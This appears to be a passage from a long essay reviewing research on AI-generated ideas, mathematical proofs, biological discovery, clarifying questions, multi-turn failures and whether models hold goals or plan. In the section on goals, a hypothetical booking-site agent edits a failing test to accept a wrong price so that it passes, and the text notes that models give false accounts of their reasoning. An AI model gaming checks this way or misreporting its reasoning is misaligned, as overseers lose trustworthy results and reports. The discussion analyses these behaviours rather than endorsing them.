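A proposal may also look original because nobody has yet tried it and found out that it does not work. In the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si's team randomly assigned proposals from people and from the model to 43 expert researchers, who carried them out. Each of them spent more than 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper, and other experts reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists the average change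 in score between the proposal and the finished project:

| Score | Model's ideas | Human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Reviewers of the proposals scored the model's ideas higher than the human ideas for effectiveness, 6.00 against 4.83. Once the projects were finished, the model's ideas scored lower, 4.13 against 4.78, though with so few projects this difference was not statistically significant. Reviewers of a proposal can only guess whether a method will work, and they evidently overestimated the model's ideas. Stricter reviewing of finished papers cannot explain the whole pattern, because it would have lowered the human scores by a similar amount. The fall in novelty scores is harder to explain, since an idea that fails can still be new. Perhaps reviewers can see more easily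 from a finished paper how much a method shares with earlier ones.

In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) gave 13 experts 50 research documents written by language models and asked them to look for earlier work that resembled each one. The experts concluded that 24% of the documents either paraphrased an existing method step by step or borrowed heavily from one. None of these documents acknowledged the source, and automatic plagiarism detectors missed the overlap.

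This exposes a weakness in the first study by Si's team, because a reviewer who has not read the earlier paper will score a reworded copy as novel. The 24% would be more informative if experts had searched just as hard for earlier versions of human proposals, since people also reinvent methods and omit sources. Resemblance does not prove copying, but an idea is not new to the world if an earlier paper contains the same method, however the model arrived at it.

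### When "open" meant unknown to one mathematician

Mathematics offers firmer tests because a proof is either valid or not, and mathematicians keep lists of unsolved problems. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, for example, runs a website that collects the hundreds of problems Paul Erdős posed and marks each as open or solved.

In October 2025, the OpenAI manager Kevin Weil claimed that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Bloom, who runs a site that lists the problems, called this "a dramatic misinterpretation". He marked a problem "open" when he did not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published papers that he had missed. The OpenAI researchers withdrew the claim.

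The model had therefore found existing solutions. This was useful because the papers were scattered, and a keyword search can miss a solution when mathematicians in different fields describe the same problem in different terms. Still, humans had written every proof. The episode also shows that a problem's presence on a list of open problems, even one maintained by an expert, is not enough to establish that a solution is new. Someone has to search the literature for each problem first.

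### Sixty-eight problems and a fixed budget

By the summer of 2026, models had solved a number of problems that really were open. Bloom notes that many were obscure and were solved by slightly modifying well-known techniques, though a few were famous. Companies also announced successes without saying how many problems they had tried. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) set up a test for the research group Epoch AI with a list of problems fixed in advance.

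From 652 open problems, Bloom chose the 68 conjectures he considered most interesting and difficult. Each had to be one whose solution by a human would deserve a paper in a leading journal. A model had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, so that a program could check every step. It had one attempt, $300 and 72 hours per conjecture. It could run calculations and consult 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022, but had no internet access or human help.

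GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. The other four models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5, solved none. Astra solved three more in further attempts with larger budgets and different settings. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that all the attempts cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the main test.

One of the later successes concerns a conjecture about graphs. A graph is a set of points, some of which are joined by lines, and a tree is a connected graph without loops. In 1962, Erdős and Vera Sós conjectured that a graph with n points and more than (k − 2)n/2 lines contains every tree with k points, provided that n is at least k. The case k = 3 is easy to see. Six points, for example, have room for only three separate lines, so a fourth line must share a point with one of them, which creates a path through three points.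 Mathematicians had proved many special cases but not the general statement.

Astra's proof arranges the points in every possible order. It counts how often the first point in an order is joined to some later one, at position j. If the graph has m lines, the total is exactly

2m(n − 1)!

because either end of a line can come first, and the other n − 1 points can then follow in any order. A second argument shows that if the graph does not contain a given tree with k points, this total can be at most

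(k − 2)n!

Combining the two gives m ≤ (k − 2)n/2, so any graph with more lines must contain the tree.

The proof uses an old technique, counting the same thing in two ways, and introduces no new concept. But nobody had found this particular count in more than sixty years of trying. In Boden's terms the proof is exploration, and a mathematician who found it would get credit for a new idea.

Another solution disproved a conjecture that Erdős made in 1931 about sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum. The powers of two, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, have this property, but so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest of n such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra used a construction from linear algebra to prove that it can fall below any fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. While working through the proof, Bloom recast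 it in terms of lattices, or regular grids of points, which he found more natural.

Astra also solved some problems more than once. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom think its six disproofs of one conjecture used three different arguments, and its four proofs of another also used three. This counts against the idea that it was reproducing a stored solution. They are more cautious about how original the arguments are. A small change to an existing method, overlooked by everyone, may solve even a famous problem, and experts need time to tell such a change from an important new idea.

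In this test, Erdős and Bloom supplied the questions. Adamczewski and Bloom note that finding the right question is often the harder part of mathematics. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds it harder to discover the crucial intermediate statements in his work than to prove them. Litt's remark also counts somewhat in Astra's favour, because Astra had to find the intermediate statements for its proofs itself.

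### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts formed 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the web page that tracks Bloom's list, records that 17 of the 68 conjectures had solutions by 29 October, many of them from this release.

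It is less clear who chose the problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that several mathematicians doubted whether anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of them, because they were so specialised or went against what experts believed. They suspected that the model had generated these problems, which would be some evidence that it can produce new questions as well as answers. OpenAI did not respond when *Scientific American* asked about this.

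OpenAI also said that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises treating such claims as unverified until others can repeat the work with the model. OpenAI did not publish the prompts, which could have contained anything from a bare question to a detailed hint.

Lean proofs accompanied about 42% of the main results, according to Infobae. Human readers had to check the rest. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Sutherland expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. Other mathematicians complained that they could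 not follow the papers at all.

A Lean proof does not guarantee that the paper it accompanies is right. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the accompanying Lean proof did not match the paper's argument. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably does solve the problem, but by a different argument.

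A valid proof may also establish less than its announcement suggests. In late October, OpenAI said its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics. The mathematician Peter Woit objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official statement of the prize problem explicitly rules out this weak kind of existence proof unless it comes with further results.

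### Old ideas and the zeros of the zeta function

The result from the October release that outside experts have studied most closely concerns the Riemann zeta function. For large enough s, this is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and mathematicians extend it to nearly all complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The places where the function equals zero carry information about how the prime numbers are distributed. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, the Riemann hypothesis puts every zero at a real part of exactly 1/2. The weaker quasi-Riemann hypothesis says only that there is some boundary below 1 beyond which no zeros occur. One of OpenAI's manuscripts claims a boundary of 7/8 and another the weaker one of 11/12.

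Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech, whose techniques the work uses, believes the proof for 11/12 is correct, according to kwnorton's *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* (2026). No peer review had been completed by the end of October. The work on the zeta function also departed from OpenAI's usual procedure, and people edited the text for readability, so it is weaker evidence of what the model does from a single prompt.

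In Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), Dunn describes the proof as "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Mathematicians had long expected that a proof would need new concepts, but on this description the model found one by recombining existing ideas. Maksym Radziwiłł, whose techniques the proof also uses, calls its implications "staggering".

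Tim Gowers took a similar view of an earlier result, an OpenAI model's disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, he said that the model had used highly non-trivial mathematics by human authors, but that the solution itself had not been credited to a human, "and nor should it be in my view". Almost all human proofs also borrow techniques, so a defender of the recombination view who cites the borrowed mathematics as evidence against originality would have to deny that those proofs are original too.

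In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the full Riemann hypothesis, and he released 17 million lines of Lean code. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, independent mathematicians ran several proof-checking programs, which accepted every step. This is strong evidence that the proof is valid.

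It is harder to say which ideas came from the model. In a statement that Zvi quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says that the plan to combine two quite different ideas from a simpler problem was his, and that he guided the work to the right setting. He credits Claude with much of what followed, including a suggestion, which he expected to astonish other mathematicians, about how long a chain of certain constructions had to be. This account is unusually specific about who contributed what, but it comes from one participant, who works for the company that makes Claude.

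Experts who read Alpöge's outline could not understand it, and one told Quanta Magazine that the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously. A computer can confirm that each step follows from the last even if no one knows which steps are new. Terence Tao had said in March that a proof would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Mathematicians will have to understand the proof before they can say whether it contains either.

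### An enzyme system with two claimants

In biology, a model can propose a discovery from data, but somebody has to do experiments to determine its significance. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The company's scientists had asked it to search a DNA database for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 agents worked for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 of these enzymes and narrowed them to the 20 most compelling. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an unusual enzyme. The gene-editing tool CRISPR comes from a bacterial system with a similar pattern.

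People therefore chose the family of enzymes, but the agents had to decide what was interesting. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that Anthropic concedes earlier research had already identified the enzyme. Anthropic claims that the pattern is new, as is the proposal that the pattern and the enzyme belong to one system. Anthropic's own scientists did the laboratory work, the results have not been peer-reviewed, and nobody yet knows what the system does.

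Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes for four years. He says in The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) that they had identified the associated RNA molecules more than a year earlier. They had not published the finding, but they had used Claude for three years to write code and draft manuscripts. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* adds that he had uploaded drafts of his thesis, and that his group had analysed the same 2022 experimental data that Anthropic says its agents found by themselves. He worries that Anthropic used his material to train later models.

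Anthropic replied that it did not train Claude on users' conversations, that its biologists had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. No public evidence shows that Claude learned of the pattern from Mestre. According to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), two mathematicians, one of them Alpöge, had made a similar accusation against OpenAI over the Navier–Stokes problem, but OpenAI denied it.

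If Mestre's account of his work and Anthropic's denial are both accurate, Claude came up on its own with an idea that Mestre had already had. Mestre's work would then be independent evidence that the pattern is real. If his drafts did reach the training data, Claude may only have recovered what he had told it.

Anthropic could test whether a Claude model had memorised passages from Mestre's unpublished drafts, using comparable new text as a control. A positive result would be strong evidence that the model had been trained on the drafts. A negative result would be less informative, because a model can learn a fact from a document without being able to reproduce its wording.

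## Is an exchange with a language model a dialogue?

Mestre used Claude for three years by typing requests and reading the replies. Most people would call that a conversation, since each message responded to the one before. Bender and colleagues argued in 2021 that a language model produces text without any communicative intent or any model of the reader's state of mind, which would mean that only Mestre was communicating.

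### What a dialogue requires

In 1957, the philosopher Paul Grice analysed what it is to mean something by an utterance. He argued that the speaker must intend the hearer to believe or do something, partly because the hearer recognises that intention. In one of his examples, someone leaves another man's handkerchief at a murder scene so that a detective will suspect that man. Even if the detective does suspect him, the person who left the handkerchief has not told the detective anything, because the plan works only if the detective does not recognise the intention behind it.

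A dialogue also needs common ground, which is what the parties take each other to know and accept. According to Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan (1991), people build it by looking for evidence that the other person has understood well enough for their present purposes. This evidence can be a nod, a fitting answer or a question like "Do you mean the blue one?" If it points to a misunderstanding, they clear it up before going on.

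Finally, people are responsible for what they assert. According to the philosopher Robert Brandom, a speaker who asserts something takes on a duty to give reasons for it if challenged, and allows others to repeat it on the speaker's authority.

Suppose Nadia is writing to her landlord about a broken boiler and asks an assistant to "cut the second paragraph". She wants it shorter, but "cut" could also mean "delete". The assistant might ask which she means, then shorten the paragraph and tell her that it still gives the date the boiler broke. Or it might delete the paragraph and tell her that the letter is ready to send.

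| Requirement | If the assistant asks | If the assistant guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Communicative intent | Nadia wants the assistant to recognise what she is asking for, and her answer makes this clear | Nadia wants the same, but the assistant acts on a different reading |
| Common ground | The question and answer settle what "cut" means before the letter changes | Nothing settles it unless Nadia notices the gap and explains |
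| Responsibility | Somebody has to answer for the claim that the date is still there | Somebody has to answer for the claim that the letter is ready |

Nadia's part in the exchange would be the same if she were writing to a human assistant. The dispute is about whether the software's question is a real attempt to find out what she meant, and who is responsible if the date is missing.

### A picture of the user

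In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested whether Meta's chat model LLaMa2Chat-13B represents the person it is answering. They had language models write thousands of conversations with users of a given age, gender, education or social class, then trained linear probes to read these attributes from the chat model's vectors. On new conversations, the probes were right 94–98% of the time.

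These probes read the vector at the end of an unfinished sentence that the researchers added, such as "I think the age of this user is", so the model may have inferred the age only because of that sentence. But a second set of probes, which read the vector at the end of the user's own message, still scored 91–96%. A bigger weakness is that the users were invented. The instructions for writing the conversations were to reflect the user's gender, for example, which encourages stereotypes, and real people are probably harder to classify.

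The researchers also changed the model's representation of the user by adding the second set of directions to its vectors. For each attribute, they asked the model 30 questions under two user settings, such as "adolescent" and "older adult". GPT-4 correctly matched the two answers to the two settings for 93–100% of the questions, where guessing would give 50%. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the model first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's social class to low, it answered that there were no direct flights.

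The model therefore represents some facts about its reader, such as age and class, and the representation affects its replies. To help Nadia, an assistant may also need to work out her state of mind, such as what she wants or mistakenly believes.

### What a character believes

Psychologists test whether children can track beliefs with stories like the one about Ann's letter. If Ann was out of the room when Tom moved the letter to the shelf, she will look for it in the drawer. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, studied how Llama 3 70B handles similar stories. In one, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. The researchers propose that the model finds the answer in four steps:

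1. It marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind.
2. It stores the marks for Carla and the cup in the vector for "coffee", along with the mark "second drink".
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, attention uses their marks to find the matching vector and retrieves "second drink".
4. Attention then uses "second drink" to find the word "coffee".

If this is right, there should be a stage at which the vector at the end of the prompt contains "second drink" but not yet "coffee". To test this, the researchers copied the corresponding vector from another story, where the right answer was "tea", the first drink mentioned, into the story about Bob and Carla. When they did this after layer 56, the model answered "tea". Between layers 34 and 52, it answered "beer", which is the first drink in Bob and Carla's story but the right answer to neither question.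 The pattern was consistent across 80 cases, and a simple association between words would not predict it.

However, Carla's belief about the cup matches what she poured into it, so this experiment mainly shows how the model keeps track of who did what. Belief matters more when the story says that one character can see the other. Prakash and colleagues found that the model then creates an extra mark linking the observer to the person observed, and uses it to update what the observer believes. All these stories followed a template, and the experiments used only questions that the model had answered correctly.

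Carla is also a character in a text, whereas Bender and colleagues' claim was about the reader. The same mechanism might track what Nadia believes, but neither study changed a model's record of a user's beliefs to see whether its replies changed. The two studies' results do undermine the idea that language models have nothing that could represent another person's point of view.

### Asking or guessing

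A model could represent its user well and still fail to check what she means. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) took real conversations in which one person taught, comforted or tried to persuade another, and had GPT-3.5 write that person's next message. They counted clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgements such as "I see". GPT-3.5's messages were on average 77.5% less likely than the human ones to contain these. In one conversation, a student said she was the leader of her class, like a president or mayor. The teacher asked, "Oh, like a head girl?", but GPT-3.5 congratulated her.

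In the emotional support conversations, about 13% of human messages and 1% of GPT-3.5's did nothing but acknowledge what the other had said. This comparison is a little unfair, because an assistant that writes a full reply each time will rarely send a bare "I see". Clarifying questions are a better test. They made up 3% of the human messages and none of GPT-3.5's.

Shaikh and colleagues also concluded that training on people's preferences makes the problem worse. They compared two versions of the model Mistral, one with this training and one without. The version with the training matched the timing of human questions and acknowledgements less well. It asked follow-up questions in 16% of messages, down from 20%, but gave acknowledgements in 19%, up from 12%.

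Models may fail to ask for clarification even when they can tell that a question is unclear. For example, "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) found that most of the models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, often classified 60–80% of such questions as ambiguous when told to judge them. When told to answer them, the models asked for clarification at most about 5% of the time. The models also classified many clear questions as ambiguous, so the 60–80% figure overstates how well they recognise ambiguity. Su and Cardie suspect that training rewards complete answers over questions.

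Newer models still tend to guess what the user means. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on ambiguous requests from a simulated user, who had one reading in mind and revealed it only when the model asked about it or got it wrong. Depending on the task, only 19–38% of the conversations were free of wrong guesses, repeated questions and irrelevant questions.

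These low scores partly reflect the test's design. One task had 1,142 ambiguous questions with 3,649 possible readings in total, and the simulated user took each reading in turn. A model that never asks for clarification and always makes the same guess can match only one reading of each question, so at most 31% of its conversations can be error-free. GPT-5.4 scored 32% on this task, about what a model would score if it guessed plausibly and rarely asked.

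When the researchers told GPT-5.4 to ask about ambiguities, its wrong guesses on this task fell from 0.81 to 0.28 per conversation, but its repeated questions rose from 0.12 to 1.83. A more detailed prompt, based on a review of earlier mistakes, raised the share of error-free conversations on all three tasks, to between 32% and 45%. Instructions can therefore partly correct the model's tendency not to ask, but it still has trouble choosing which questions to ask.

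### Feeling understood

According to *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), assistants increasingly ask clarifying questions. The researchers gave 180 people everyday decisions with fixed requirements, such as choosing a smart lock that could be installed within a week. The assistant first asked half of the participants two questions about their preferences, such as whether they wanted to fit the lock themselves. Everyone then received one recommendation that met all the requirements and two that each failed to meet one.

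People who had answered questions felt better understood. They also spent less time checking the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including flawed ones. They were more likely to accept a mistake in a part of the plan that a question had covered than in other parts.

People who judge common ground by how a conversation feels can be misled. The assistant's questions gave people the impression that it had understood their needs, but it then ignored a requirement they could have checked. The recommendations may also have contributed to this impression, because they matched the preferences people had just given.

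### Tasks that arrive in pieces

Common ground has to last beyond one question and answer. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested this by splitting tasks into several messages. One task asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. Eight melt in an hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then adds the details one message at a time. The melting comes last, so a model that answers just before it will give three hours and then have to replace that answer.

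Researchers ran more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models on programming, mathematics, writing and other tasks. On average, the models scored 39% lower when they received a task in pieces than when they received it whole. When the researchers listed the same pieces in a single message, the models kept 95% of their original score, so the wording of the pieces explains little of the drop.

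Each model attempted each task ten times, which allowed the researchers to separate ability from reliability. They measured unreliability as

U = P₉₀ − P₁₀

where P₉₀ is the 90th percentile of the scores on a task and P₁₀ the 10th. Splitting the tasks lowered P₉₀, the score in a good run, by 16% on average, but more than doubled U. The models could therefore often still solve a split task, but they did so much less consistently. Laban and colleagues found that the models tended to answer too early, fill in missing details with assumptions and then rely on those answers. Repeating all the earlier details in every message recovered only part of the loss.

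The problem was smaller by 2026 but had not gone away. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team retested the task on newer models and found a drop of 33%, although this seems to be relative to the single-message list. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the original comparison and measured the loss in points out of 100. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points and Grok 4.5 lost 16.4, compared with 19.3 for the older GPT-4o.

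*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports a similar drop on questions that require several facts, even when the model can look up documents. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 for the first question in a thread to 59.0 for the third. That result is harder to interpret because a patient's later questions may be more difficult.

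Li and colleagues also tested whether a model's own earlier replies mislead it. They replaced all of them with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its last reply again. This raised the average score by 2.7 points. Scores rose by 22 points on tasks where the model had to issue commands to other software but fell by 13 on programming, so earlier replies can contain useful work as well as bad guesses.

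These studies did not test people on the split tasks, so it is unclear how much better people would do. Someone who heard only that Jay was preparing for a snowball fight would probably ask how many snowballs he needed. A model that answers straight away treats details as agreed when nobody has mentioned them. This is a failure to build common ground, but it does not show that the models cannot build it, because they combined the pieces correctly in many runs.

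### Who is speaking?

Even if a language model always handled clarification perfectly, it would still be an open question whether anyone means anything by its words. Accounts of who is speaking differ mainly over how the words relate to the model that produces them.

In *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), the computer scientist Jacob Andreas argues that a model that predicts text well should infer what sort of author wrote it and continue as that author would, because the people who wrote the training data had beliefs and aims that affected their choice of words. For example, a restaurant review that opens with a complaint about cold soup is unlikely to end by recommending the place. On this account, a model can represent a writer's communicative intent without having any itself, much as a novelist can write a character's threat without meaning it.

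Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds compare a chatbot to an actor in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023). In one of their examples, the chatbot says it has thought of an object and the user tries to guess it by asking questions. If the user gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits its earlier answers. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits. It seems never to have chosen an object, and to have said it had because the role called for it.

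This example depends on the chatbot having nowhere to record its choice. An assistant that writes private notes before replying can record the object there and stick to it. A model might also settle on an object internally, as Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to do with rhymes. Researchers could test this by looking for a representation of the object before the chatbot names it, and then changing that representation.

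Comparing a chatbot to an actor also suggests that it could play any part, but a commercial assistant mostly plays one, which developers give it through post-training. Lin notes that two versions of the same base model can behave quite differently after this training. Because post-training changes the model's parameters, the assistant character is more lasting than a part that an actor drops after the show. But a consistent character need not mean what it says, since an actor can play the same television role for years without meaning the lines. Lin treats language models as simulators of discourse and warns against taking a fluent style as evidence of beliefs or desires. Whether the simulated assistant has goals is a separate question.

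Others think there is no speaker. Durt, in *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, distinguishes the text around a word, or "co-text", from the wider situation in which people use it. For instance, "This is a very insightful paper" may be praise or sarcasm, depending on the situation. Durt argues that a language model only relates text to other text, and that its output has meaning because readers connect it to their own lives. He does not consider models mere parrots, because the patterns they learn come from people who used words in real situations.

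*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) compares the impression of a mind behind a chatbot's words to seeing a face in the clouds. People had this impression in the 1960s with ELIZA, a chatbot that replied using simple rules. Zheng and colleagues' experiment is further evidence that readers overestimate how much software understands.

But readers do not supply everything. When Prakash's team copied a vector between two stories, Llama's answer changed from "coffee" to "beer" regardless of what any reader believed. ELIZA had no comparable record of who had poured what. Durt can reply that Llama derived its record from text alone, so it is still only co-text. The remaining disagreement would then be about whether relations learned from text can amount to meaning.

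### Who answers for what it says?

A company can be held responsible for what its chatbot says even if the chatbot means nothing by it. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger because a chatbot on its website had wrongly told him that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal held the airline responsible, as it would have for any other page on the website.

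The duty to give reasons is different, because it normally falls on the speaker. An assistant will readily explain or withdraw a claim if a user challenges it. However, Chen and colleagues cite evidence that language models often give convincing but false explanations of how they arrived at an answer. An assistant may still offer a good argument for its claim, which is often all the user needs, but that argument may not be what led the assistant to make the claim.

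### Persuasion without intent

Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This effectiveness alone does not show that the systems were trying to change people's minds.

A language model's success at persuading people does not show that it intends to persuade them. Suppose a charity produces a thousand versions of a letter by changing words at random, tests them all and keeps the one that brings in the most money. The winning letter may raise more than any fundraiser could, but the letter does not intend anything. Training that rewards persuasive replies could select effective wording in a similar way. The charity intends to raise money, and so does anyone who instructs a language model to ask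 for donations, but their intention is not the model's. Intent does not require success either, since a canvasser whom everyone turns away still means what she says.

Combining a persuasion test with an intervention would give better evidence. If a donor thinks that charities waste money, a good canvasser will talk about costs. Researchers could change a model's representation of what the donor believes and see whether it switches to an argument that suits the new belief. If it did, that would show that the model uses its representation of the donor's beliefs to choose its words. For this to count as communicative intent in Grice's sense, the model would also have to choose those words with the aim of bringing about the donation, partly by getting the donor to recognize that aim.

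## Do language models pursue goals?

On Grice's account, a language model without goals could not mean anything by what it writes. It is hard to say whether language models have goals, partly because people use the word "goal" in several senses.

### Four senses of "goal"

Suppose a hotel asks an agent to repair its booking website, which charges guests for one night too many. One of the website's automatic tests fails because of this mistake. At least four things could count as the agent's goal here.

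| Sense of "goal" | In the example | Where to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Training objective | Predicting the next token and, later in training, writing code that passes tests | The training program |
| Instruction | Charging guests for the right number of nights | The prompt |
| Internal state that selects actions by their expected result | A representation of the tests passing, which leads the agent to choose edits that would bring this about | The model's internal activity |
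| Stable preference | A tendency to favour code that works over code that only passes its tests, whatever the task | Behaviour in many different situations |

The agent might instead leave the calculation unchanged and edit the failing test to accept the wrong price. This would not follow the instruction, but it could have earned a full score in training if nobody had protected the tests.

The edit alone does not show whether an internal state selected it. The agent may have compared two edits and chosen the one that would make the test pass sooner, or it may habitually edit whichever file is named in the error message. The edit is also weak evidence of a stable preference, because the same model might leave the test alone if the prompt mentioned that guests had complained.

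A trained model does not necessarily pursue its training objective, and it does not calculate a loss when it generates text. Lin also separates competence at a task from agency, so a successful repair would not by itself show that the agent wanted anything.

### Learning from results

During pretraining, a model learns to predict existing text. If that text contains a programmer's mistake, the model learns to predict the mistake. Its predictions do not affect what comes next in the text.

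Reinforcement learning on outcomes works differently. The model writes a whole attempt τ, and a program gives the attempt a reward R(τ), such as 1 if the code passes its tests and 0 if it fails. Training tries to raise the average reward J over the attempts that the model makes with its current parameters θ. The simplest method changes the parameters in the direction

∇J(θ) = average of [R(τ) × Σₜ ∇ log p(aₜ | everything before aₜ)]

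where aₜ is the t-th token that the model wrote. Every token in a successful attempt becomes more probable, including those of an early decision to open a certain file that only paid off fifty steps later. Developers usually subtract the average reward from R, so that the tokens of unsuccessful attempts become less probable.

This kind of training selects behaviour by its results, including behaviour nobody has ever written down. It favours an agent that tries another route when the first one fails over one that always follows the same routine. But if the training tasks are all alike, a routine may earn just as much reward, so training on outcomes can also produce habits.

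To test whether an animal acts from habit or pursues a goal, psychologists train a rat to press a lever for food, then make the food unattractive, for example by letting the rat eat its fill. The rat should stop if it was pressing the lever to get the food, but may carry on if it was pressing from habit. A similar test for the hotel's agent would be to tell it that the hotel is about to delete the tests and cares only about the price. If the agent still spent most of its effort on passing the tests, habit would be the better explanation.

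### Planning a rhyme

Researchers can also look inside a model for a state that represents a future result and selects the steps towards it. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhymes, using the same method they had used to trace how it links Dallas to Austin. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

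The model seems to have selected possible rhymes before writing this second line, rather than improvising and looking for a rhyme only when it reached the last word. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", changing the middle of the line as well as its last word.

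The team then added features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in a random sample of 25 poems. In 70% of cases, the next line ended with the added word. After a first line about the moon's gentle light, for example, the "green" features led the model to write "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In the carrot poem, adding the "green" features at any other token had no effect.

This is good evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku can choose words to lead up to a word it has planned for later in the line. However, the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Either their method missed some plans or the model does not always make one.

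### How general is this planning?

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for planning. First, the model must represent a later word, and that representation must cause the model to write the word (forward planning). Second, the same representation must cause the model to write earlier words that lead up to the later one (backward planning). A model completing "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", but this is not backward planning, because the model could predict the next word, "is", without representing "Austin".

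They tested five Qwen-3 models with prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The model has to write "an" if it is going to write "accountant", but "a" is much more common in English. The two smallest models always wrote "a", while the largest, with 14 billion parameters, wrote "an" in over 80% of the cases that required it. Switching off the features for the planned word made "an" less likely. Multiplying the activity of those features by five made "an" much more likely in cases that the models had got wrong, whereas multiplying randomly chosen features did not help.

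The same models did little planning in poetry. The larger ones completed more than half of the couplets with a correct rhyme. They often identified a rhyme in advance but seldom used it to shape the words before it.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion from 23 models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. For each pair of rhymes, such as "-ing" and "-ight", they calculated the direction

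s = 1.5 × (average vector for first lines ending in "-ight" − average vector for first lines ending in "-ing")

and added it to one token at the end of the first line. One model had followed a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". After the intervention, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

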